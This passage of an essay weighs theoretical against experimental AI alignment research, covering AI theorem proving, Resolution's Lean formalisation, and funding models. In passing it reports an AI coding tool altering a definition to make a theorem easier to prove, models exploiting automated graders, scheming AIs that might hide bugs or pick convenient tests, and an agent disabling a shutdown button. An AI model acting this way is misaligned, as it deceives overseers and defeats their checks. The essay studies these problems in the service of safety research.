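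A later result shows how useful this test can be. Wilson Wu, later a lead author of ARC's paper on random networks, worked with Gross and others on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Previously published explanations gave no useful bound on the networks' accuracy. A more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every case. In related work, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues looked for a faster way to bound the non-linear layers of a transformer that had learned clock arithmetic. They found that its neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

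Scaling these proofs up is difficult because every explanation leaves small errors that seem to have no structure. Suppose an explanation is off by up to 0.001 in each of a million places. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be around 1 or less. But unless a proof can establish that the errors largely cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1,000, which would make almost any bound useless.

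ARC's estimators avoid this by treating errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which means giving up the guarantee. The assumption is reasonable for random weights but could fail in a trained network. Winer worries that it could fail in deceptive models, whose individual parts might look harmless but work together to cause harm, and wants estimators to break a network into pieces that can't "conspire".

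## Does AI that proves theorems change the comparison?

MIRI gave up general theory in 2024, largely because its leaders expected the work to take too long. At the time, people had to find nearly every proof themselves. In 2026 AI systems became better than people at solving open problems in mathematics, so a researcher who can state a theorem about safety may now get a proof of it quickly.

### What AI proved in 2026

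In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 AI agents under its mathematicians' direction had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where a solution that starts out smooth breaks down. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems.

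On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement with 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is relevant to alignment because a safety guarantee says that something always holds, and a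 search for counterexamples can't establish that.

Ordinary results may matter more to alignment than famous ones. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Many theorems about agents are not especially hard to prove once someone has stated them; the proof that two FairBots cooperate, for example, takes a few lines.

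### A week's work on singularities

The case closest to alignment comes from Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate, and Jesse Hoogland, who tracked a language model's learning coefficient through training. Resolution had AI agents translate a proof of an important theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean.

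A singularity of a curve or surface is a point where it isn't smooth, such as a sharp tip or a crossing. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that, for shapes defined over the real or complex numbers, suitable changes of coordinates can always remove singularities. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp tip at the origin. Substituting y = tx gives t²x² = x³. Away from the tip this means x = t², a smooth parabola.

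Singular learning theory needs Hironaka's theorem because the best settings of a network's weights usually form a shape with singularities. The learning coefficient describes how much room the low-loss settings take up, which is hard to measure near a singularity. The theorem provides coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. For instance, substituting *b* = *ta* turns the loss *a*² + *b*² into *a*²(1 + *t*²), which is below a small threshold *e* only when |*a*| is below about √*e*. This change of coordinates also scales areas by |*a*|, so the area of the low-loss region is proportional to (√*e*)², or *e*. The learning coefficient is the exponent of *e*, which is 1 in this example.

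Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a Resolution researcher first worked with agents on two plans. One was a high-level outline for people to read, and the other was a 112-page plan that divided the proof into very small steps and closely followed the published literature. The researcher then put one agent in charge, which created other agents to work out the mathematics informally, write the Lean code and check that the project stayed on track. Besides the plans, the agents needed little more than some written skills that Resolution had drawn from earlier projects.

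The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000, or roughly 22 cents a line. The agents generated around 500 tokens for each line in the finished library. A line of code seldom has more than a few dozen tokens, so most of their output must have been reasoning, drafts and checks.

The researcher therefore chose the theorem and made many of the decisions about how to break it up, while earlier mathematicians had supplied the proof. Resolution reports that it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory and can now automate more of the theory, including work on sampling. It hopes this will help it shape how models learn, which it calls patterning.

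Resolution itself reported these early benefits. The formalisation is useful because agents can now build on Hironaka's theorem and have Lean check the result, but it contains no new fact about neural networks and doesn't narrow the gap between the theory's Bayesian learner and real training.

### Why cheap proofs might favour theory

When AI produces research faster than people can read it, people need a way to discard the bad work. Resolution argues that theory is a better filter than experiments, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Suppose agents propose 1,000 conjectures, of which ten are true, and an experiment passes every true one and 5% of the false ones. About 50 false conjectures would pass along with the ten true ones. If Lean accepts proofs of ten of the conjectures, all ten are true. A second, independent experiment with the same error rate would cut the 50 false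 ones to two or three, so experiments can also be a good filter, but each round takes more time and computation.

A proof is also safer to accept from an untrusted AI than an experimental result is. An AI that wanted to mislead people could choose convenient test cases for an experiment or hide a bug in the code, but it couldn't get Lean to accept an invalid proof unless Lean itself had a bug. Formal proof is one of the strongest ways to evaluate research, and Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks strong evaluation of the research itself is probably necessary to get good alignment work from scheming AIs, which secretly work against their developers.

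Funders have started to back this argument. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, while MIRI's agent foundations work averaged about four visible researchers. RESI also expects AI tools to speed up its work on provable safety.

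Resolution still plans to combine proofs with experiments. Its theories will be "toy" ones, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that a further experiment could reduce. One of Resolution's aims is to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training time and data. The proofs would rest on assumptions about the training process, and Resolution does not aim to prove such a guarantee for neural networks. It also isn't confident that automated research will work in time.

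### A proof checker can't judge a definition

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It doesn't check that the statement means what its author thinks it means, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easily a Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" produces a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who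 saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

In ordinary mathematics, trying to prove a theorem often exposes a wrong definition. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The company Axiom has formalised it, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the most unusual groups, and describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false.

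Safety definitions lack this protection because a definition that is too weak makes a theorem easier to prove. If "accepts shutdown" means only that the agent stops whenever someone presses its button, then an agent that locks the button in a steel box meets the definition, because nobody can press it. Lean would accept a proof that this agent "accepts shutdown". Soares and colleagues avoided this mistake by also requiring that the agent never prevent anyone from pressing the button. They saw the need for that condition by thinking about what people want from a shutdown button, which a proof checker cannot do.

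AI can make the problem worse. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal that covers agent foundations, reports that Claude Code sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. People can prevent this by writing the statements themselves and leaving only the proofs to AI. That works well when the statement is much shorter than the proof, but a realistic definition of safety could be very long.

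### Work that people can only think about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is work meant to improve a clear numerical score, such as much AI capabilities research. "Normal science" is harder, but people have good methods for judging whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting, people mostly have to evaluate ideas by thinking about them, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

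Carlsmith puts mathematics in normal science, alongside most experimental work on alignment. So some of general theory is easy to evaluate and some is hard. AI can prove a theorem about ideal agents and Lean can check the proof, but someone still has to argue that the ideal agent resembles a trained network and that the assumptions are fair. Kosoy asked about these points in judging whether a theorem applies to a real system. Making proofs easier to produce helps only with Kosoy's other question, which is how strong the evidence for the formal statement is.

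The need for conceptual work limits how much AI that proves theorems can speed up theory. If a project takes eight months of proving and four months of choosing definitions and judging whether they fit, even instant proofs would only cut it from twelve months to four. Conceptual work probably takes a larger share of the time in agent foundations, where researchers still disagree about what an agent is, than in cryptography or learning theory, where many definitions are settled.

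Carlsmith's proposed order of work would also make general theory depend on experiments for its hardest part, the conceptual questions. Automated experimental research could first test ways of overseeing AI and predicting how it behaves in new situations. Researchers could then use those methods to decide when to trust AI with conceptual questions.

### Experiments are getting cheaper too

Easier proofs favour theory only if experiments haven't become easier at the same rate. Resolution itself says that better coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025. Clark reports that one researcher at the startup Mirendil, working with AI, trained a respectable coding model from scratch in three and a half months with under $10 million of computing. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more.

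The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Much of that research is experimental, so AI is evidently making experiments more productive too. But the estimate measures how fast models improve, not the resources an experiment takes, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There is no comparable estimate for alignment experiments or alignment theory.

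AI has probably helped theorem proving more than experiments. It can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs a model to study and, often, a training run that takes days or weeks. Outside researchers may not have access to the latest models. Faster AI progress also makes findings about one model go out of date sooner, while a theorem stays true. But it also gives theorists less time to turn a theorem into something developers can use.

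### The theorem or the understanding

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies that treat these problems as a benchmark can solve them without producing such ideas.

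Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

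Alignment researchers can sometimes leave a proof to machines if they understand the theorem it proves. People who use encryption don't need to understand why a security reduction works, as long as someone understands what it guarantees and under what assumption. The same would apply to a checked proof that a particular AI system never takes a certain action. ARC is looking for explanations of neural networks that only an algorithm could use.

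Theorems about ideal agents nearly always have an assumption that doesn't fit, and repairing them requires understanding the proof. Payor avoided the obstacle to tiling by seeing which step of the argument needed Löb's theorem and changing a definition so that the step was no longer needed. A proof that nobody has read gives little help with such a repair. *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026), posted on 6 December, describes an example. An anonymous sender had given Bhatt and Kollár 4.5 million lines of Lean that prove the resolution of singularities in settings that Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover, including number systems where adding 1 to itself a prime number of times gives 0. The code compiled after several days. A language model had looked through the code and written the accompanying explanations, which Bhatt and Kollár had only glanced at and did not guarantee to be correct.

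Even a readable explanation may describe a different argument from the one Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem still holds, but anyone who wants to know why it is true has to study the Lean version.

AI can help with part of this problem by making Levins's test for robust theorems much less work to do thoroughly. Each time researchers changed an assumption, AI could look for a new proof or a counterexample. They would learn which assumptions matter, even if they never read most of the proofs.

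AI that proves theorems would do less for agent foundations, where the immediate aim was often to think more clearly about goals and reasoning. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Correct Lean proofs alone will not resolve someone's confusion about what it means for an AI to have a goal.

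## How should researchers divide their effort?

Theory becomes a better use of effort when proofs take less work to produce, but researchers still have to decide how much of it to do. They were arguing about this long before AI could prove theorems, and many of their arguments go back to a disagreement between Christiano and MIRI.

### Messy AI or principled AI

In 2017, Jessica Taylor described the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI's leaders. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, the kind that gradient descent or another brute-force search produces. MIRI's leaders wanted AI built on principles that people understood, as Bayesian statistics is built on probability theory. Both sides agreed that a very capable AI could have absurd goals, that it would probably try to gain resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing one failure at a time wouldn't be enough.

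MIRI's leaders thought researchers could often resolve their confusion about thinking by working out what algorithm the mind was running. Minimax, a standard method for planning in games, picks the move that leaves you best off after your opponent's best reply. Someone could have discovered it by noticing how they think during a game, so when a machine uses minimax, we know why it makes a move. MIRI wanted a similar account of intelligence in general. A neural network may learn to predict accurately which mathematical statements are true, but we don't learn from it how to reason about unproved statements.

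Christiano argued that because alignment researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers, they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, and should look for ways to align whatever kind turns out to work. He also believed that almost every technical problem has either a solution or a good reason why it can't be solved. A researcher should therefore alternate between proposing methods and looking for a reason why no method could work. Finding such a reason would help convince people that they had to coordinate to stay safe.

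Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than either side, doubted that anyone would find such a reason. He thought aligned AI was almost certainly possible but might take much longer to build than unaligned AI, for many messy reasons that no theorem would capture. Almost ten years later, researchers have neither a general method nor a proof that none exists, as we would expect if Dai was right.

The two sides were closer than this suggests, since both wanted to know how simple rules of reasoning can work on problems that give no quick feedback, as when astronomers make predictions about distant galaxies. Christiano favoured using agent foundations to study that question.

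### How concrete should the work be?

In *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Thane Ruthenis advises researchers to choose the project with the narrowest scope that would still be enough to solve alignment. Someone who catalogues every neuron in one language model will at first learn things true of all language models, but will eventually learn only about that one. Someone who begins with a theory of all algorithms will eventually get to AI, since an AI is an algorithm, but probably too late. With unlimited time, either project would lead to a solution.

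The rule is sensible, but people who disagree about AI will apply it differently. Ruthenis works on a theory of how agents represent the world. He concedes that this work is out of touch if language models only need to get bigger to become dangerous, and that it is too simple if alignment needs much finer control over an AI's design. A commenter pointed out that researchers need a solution for the first type of AGI that people build, before anyone deploys it, which is not quite the same as being quick. A solution for some other type would help only if developers switched to that type, and few would switch to a design that seemed certain to lose the race.

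Daniel Filan thinks theory should grow out of observations of real systems. People built steam engines first, then found that temperature and entropy were worth tracking, and only later developed thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. Alignment researchers could similarly study neural networks that show relevant behaviour, build tools that measure something important about them, and work towards theorems such as "in these situations, a model will never become deceptive". Filan grants that pure theory has sometimes helped by raising possibilities, such as that a trained network might pursue a goal of its own and hide it.

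This seems to me the most reasonable of the general positions, but its main example, the steam engine, gives little reassurance that theory will arrive in time. Steam engines had been in use for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of them in 1824, and engineers could wait that long because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby.

### Looking where the light is

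In December 2024, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers were working on easy problems, whether or not humanity had to solve those problems to survive. He compared the researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, even though nobody can easily measure whether it has made humanity safer, so over time the field fills up with people like him.

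Wentworth adds that many people flinch from hard problems and then find reasons to work on easier ones. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Reviewers on LessWrong were divided. One replied that much of this supposed searching under streetlights is a correct decision to work on tractable problems, and that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year. Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob is more convincing than his claim about flinching, because it doesn't depend on guessing what other people are thinking. But, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that Bob chose the wrong problem.

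The story also applies to theorists, who can pick a problem because it has a neat answer, just as experimenters can pick one because they can measure the result. In either case, the problem may not matter much. One commenter criticized most agent foundations work for this, saying that its simple models leave out how real AI systems are designed and trained, while the mathematics makes the conclusions look more rigorous than they are. The commenter suggested that physicists make progress on hard problems because they can use experiments to rule out wrong theories. Where experiments are lacking, as in string theory, physicists still argue about whether the work is worth funding.

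### Alignment work that made AI more capable

In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that much pragmatic alignment work also made AI more capable, a drawback that these arguments leave out.

Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, partly as a first step towards better AI oversight. Several also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, reasoning that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on a version trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI.

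People often defended such work by appealing to an "overhang". They argued that if careful researchers hold back, easy improvements pile up until someone makes them all at once, so it is safer to make them gradually now. Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit progress later, until almost nothing was left that could limit it.

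Researchers disagree about how much difference RLHF made. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes has pointed out that this comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the training had used the raters' own preferences. Ngo criticizes the work on RLHF because people who meant to make AI safer did something close to the opposite, but isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

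This criticism is strong against alignment researchers who built new training methods and larger models, but much weaker against model-specific analysis, such as tracing one model's computations or auditing it for hidden goals. Ngo praises Anthropic's early interpretability research. RLHF, on the other hand, is a fairly general method that works on almost any language model. Theory can speed up AI too. MIRI kept its research private by default for this reason, and Ngo is somewhat worried that Christiano's current work on explaining networks could end up the same way.

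Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. When Christiano argued for working on prosaic AGI, he treated a deep understanding of intelligence as an alternative to prosaic AGI. But developers could build AGI without that understanding while alignment researchers use it to make the AGI safe.

A commenter replied that people who hold back get almost no credit for it. In early 2023 the commenter's research group discussed how language models might improve if they had somewhere to write out their reasoning. The group published none of this and worked on theory instead, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If that experience is typical, a field that relies on voluntary restraint will lose the people who practise it.

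### Dewey's estimates

Unusually, Dewey put numbers on the value of agent theory. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey estimated that if the theory matured while relatively little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Dewey lowered this to about 10% after taking other alignment research into account.

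These figures rested on three judgements. Dewey thought there was only about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI, having found no case where such a theory had helped with a real system. The work had little support among AI researchers, including the professors whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review five of MIRI's papers. Dewey was also about 75% confident that "learning to reason from humans", which meant training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, was more promising. If that approach worked, agent theory would have little to add.

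One reader objected that Christiano's version of this approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems.

Dewey still wanted someone to fund some agent theory. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so support would make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI's researchers also had a good record of thinking about AI risk, and Dewey thought their more optimistic view deserved more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. But the work attracted few new people to the field. Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the theory could be useful, and was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

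The judgement about applicability has held up well, since nobody derived today's neural networks from a theory of ideal agents. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory depended on advanced AI being very different from the machine learning of 2017, and that has become less likely.

Dewey's judgement about learning from humans has held up only partly. Companies did train models on human writing and feedback, with extremely useful results. But Dewey hoped that people would be able to approve of the reasoning itself, so that a very harmful decision could come only from a series of steps that people endorsed. Today's models also learn by trial and error from automated graders, sometimes exploit those graders, and can solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. Learning from humans, the rival approach that lowered Dewey's estimate from 20% to 10%, has therefore turned out weaker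 than expected. This is a reason to raise the 10%, although the form that AI has taken is a reason to lower it.

Dewey also expected that if the lack of a basic theory was dangerous, some informative failures would probably appear before AI became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Failures have appeared, including Mythos 5's attacks on real people in July 2026, but so far they seem to reveal more about flaws in training and testing than about any missing theory of agents.

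### A simple model of the split

We can use a little mathematics to see how estimates like Dewey's might translate into a division of effort. Suppose that each doubling of the effort on an approach adds the same amount of value. If theory receives a share *x* of all effort and other research receives the rest, the total value is

*a* ln *x* + *b* ln(1 − *x*),

plus a constant, where *a* and *b* measure how promising each approach is. The best split is the one where a little extra effort would add equally much on either side. This happens when *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each approach gets effort in proportion to its value.

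Let *a* be 0.1, from Dewey's estimate, and let *b* be 0.5, an invented number. Theory's share is then 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. An approach a fifth as promising as the other still gets a sixth of the effort, because the first people to work on anything tend to find the easiest results.

Dewey's 10% assumes that the theory reaches maturity. If the chance of that happening in time is only 30%, *a* falls to 0.03 and theory's share to 6%. Ngo's argument has the opposite effect. If the harm from speeding up AI cancels three fifths of the value of other research, *b* falls to 0.2 and, with *a* at its original 0.1, theory's share rises to 33%.

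The chance that AI will change form matters even more, because it affects the value of both theory and other research. Suppose this chance is 20%, and theory is worth 0.34 if AI changes form and 0.04 if it doesn't, while other research is worth nothing if AI changes form and 0.625 if it doesn't. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5, as before. Theory's share drops to about 8% if the chance of a change falls to 5%, and rises to 38% if the chance rises to 50%.

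In this model, a moderately wrong split wastes little of the field's effort, so people can disagree quite a lot about the numbers without much harm. If the right share for theory is 17% and the field gives it 5%, the effect is the same as losing about 9% of all effort. Giving theory 40% is as bad as losing about 12%.

The model exaggerates the value of the first few researchers, since it makes having no theorists infinitely bad. A more realistic version replaces ln *x* with ln(1 + *n*/10), where *n* is the number of people working on theory, and does the same for other research. Theory then gets 16% of a field of 1,000 people, 10% of a field of 100, and nobody in a field of 40 or fewer. So a field should concentrate on its best approach while it is small, and can spread out as it grows.

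### Does it matter that theory is cheap?

A theorist used to need little more than a salary, while an experimenter may need a great deal of computing. In the logarithmic model, this difference in cost doesn't affect how the field should divide its money. If theory becomes half as expensive, the same money buys twice as much of it, which adds the same amount of value however much the field spends on theory.

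Headcount can be a poor guide to where the money goes, because a theorist may cost much less than an experimenter. Suppose a theorist costs $250,000 a year, an experimenter with computing costs $1 million, and the field has $60 million to spend. If theory gets a sixth of the money, that pays for 40 theorists, and the other $50 million pays for 50 experimenters. Theorists then make up 44% of the staff on 17% of the budget.

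The result about money depends on value growing with the logarithm of effort. If value grows with the square root of effort instead, each approach should get money in proportion to the square of its value, divided by its cost. With equal costs and the same values of 0.1 and 0.5, theory gets 4% of the money. If theory becomes four times cheaper, its share rises to 14%. So cheaper proofs are a reason to spend more on theory only if the extra theorems would still be useful.

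### Work that more people can't speed up

The model also treats a hundred researchers working for one year as equivalent to one researcher working for a hundred. Nate Soares argues that this is badly wrong for some alignment research. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be split among many people and finished within five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years because every step depends on the one before. No number of researchers can then finish in less than 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

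Soares thinks that people can mostly work in parallel when observing current models, while finding the right concepts more often has to happen in sequence. In mathematics and physics, a new generation has sometimes had to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone could see how to replace it. Soares would like far more people to work on agent foundations, but is too pessimistic about the field to want everyone working on it.

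His example supports starting theory early more than giving it a large share of the effort. If the work is spread over 25 years, the serial part occupies four people and the parallel part occupies 36. A fifth person on the serial part would add nothing. If AGI is only ten years away, the four lines of work can't be finished in time, so they are worthwhile only if an incomplete theory is useful.

More people could also help by trying different ideas. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, the best of 100 will usually be much better than the best of ten. One commenter simulated this and found that the expected value of the best idea grew roughly in proportion to the number tried. Each idea would still need its minimum time.

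AI may shorten that time, but only if it works faster than people do. A 25-year line of work would take two and a half years at ten times human speed, but still 25 years with a thousand copies working at human speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that, in research generally, it is implausible that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, unless people also get better at using so many researchers at once. Forecasts often assume that it does.

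### One person's choice

A researcher's best choice depends on their own skills and how many people already work in each area, as well as on the best division for the whole field. Suppose the right share for theory is 17% but only 50 of the field's 1,000 researchers work on it. In the logarithmic model, one more average researcher then adds 3.8 times as much value in theory as elsewhere. Someone equally good at both should therefore choose theory, even though other research is five times as promising overall, while someone five times as productive at experiments should still do experiments.

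In the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, a commenter recommended choosing directions that are neglected relative to the effort they deserve, and also considering one's own preferences, because they can greatly affect productivity. Ruthenis worried about people who ignore how much effort a direction deserves. For example, hardly anyone looks for alignment insights in the Bible, but that doesn't mean more people should. He also warned that choosing a project mainly because it suits you is risky, since even skilled work is worthless if the project is irrelevant.

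Advice about neglected areas can also fail if too many people take it. In the example, 117 people should move to theory. If 500 experimenters read the same argument and all moved, theory would have 55% of the field. Ngo recommends that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people besides themselves. By that rule, each of the 500 should move with a probability of about 23%. It would be better if those with the most talent for theory moved.

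### Where the money goes now

Until recently, alignment research had little money to divide. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

The UK's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications, with an average grant of roughly £450,000.

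My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's priorities, which range from information theory and cryptography, the most theoretical, to the most empirical work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that it focused on areas the AI safety community underrates. Its section on learning theory asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than idealised agents that can't.

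One of the funded projects is an AI design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, economists are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. In a third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Their project combines theory with experiments on real networks, much as Filan recommends.

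UK AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

The largest grant, $160 million from Coefficient Giving, went to Resolution. That is more than 13 times what the funder spent on the whole area in 2024. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's founders argue that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, and that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely empirical. They want theorists and experimenters in one place because, if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to do so.

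Organisations that mostly do experiments have also grown. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers smaller grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits to study models whose weights are public.

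We can't tell from these sums whether theory gets the right share. Resolution and the Alignment Project both fund a mixture of theory and experiments, and AI companies employ many alignment researchers whose salaries aren't in any list of grants. Dewey's 10% isn't a fair estimate for Resolution's work either, because Dewey was judging attempts to describe an ideal agent completely, while much of Resolution's theory concerns debate and how neural networks learn. If we give agent foundations a value of 0.1, theory about neural networks and oversight 0.3, and the study of particular models 0.4, the logarithmic model divides effort 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The 0.3 and 0.4 are invented, but the example shows that a large budget for theory needn't mean a large budget for agent foundations.

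Much more money may be coming. Stan writes that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, and Resolution expects large donations both from the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. In 2017 Dewey thought agent theory was short of funds, since MIRI could have expanded with more money. Resolution now says a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams is one of the main obstacles to spending the money. It admits that hiring them may worsen the shortage, and it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring.
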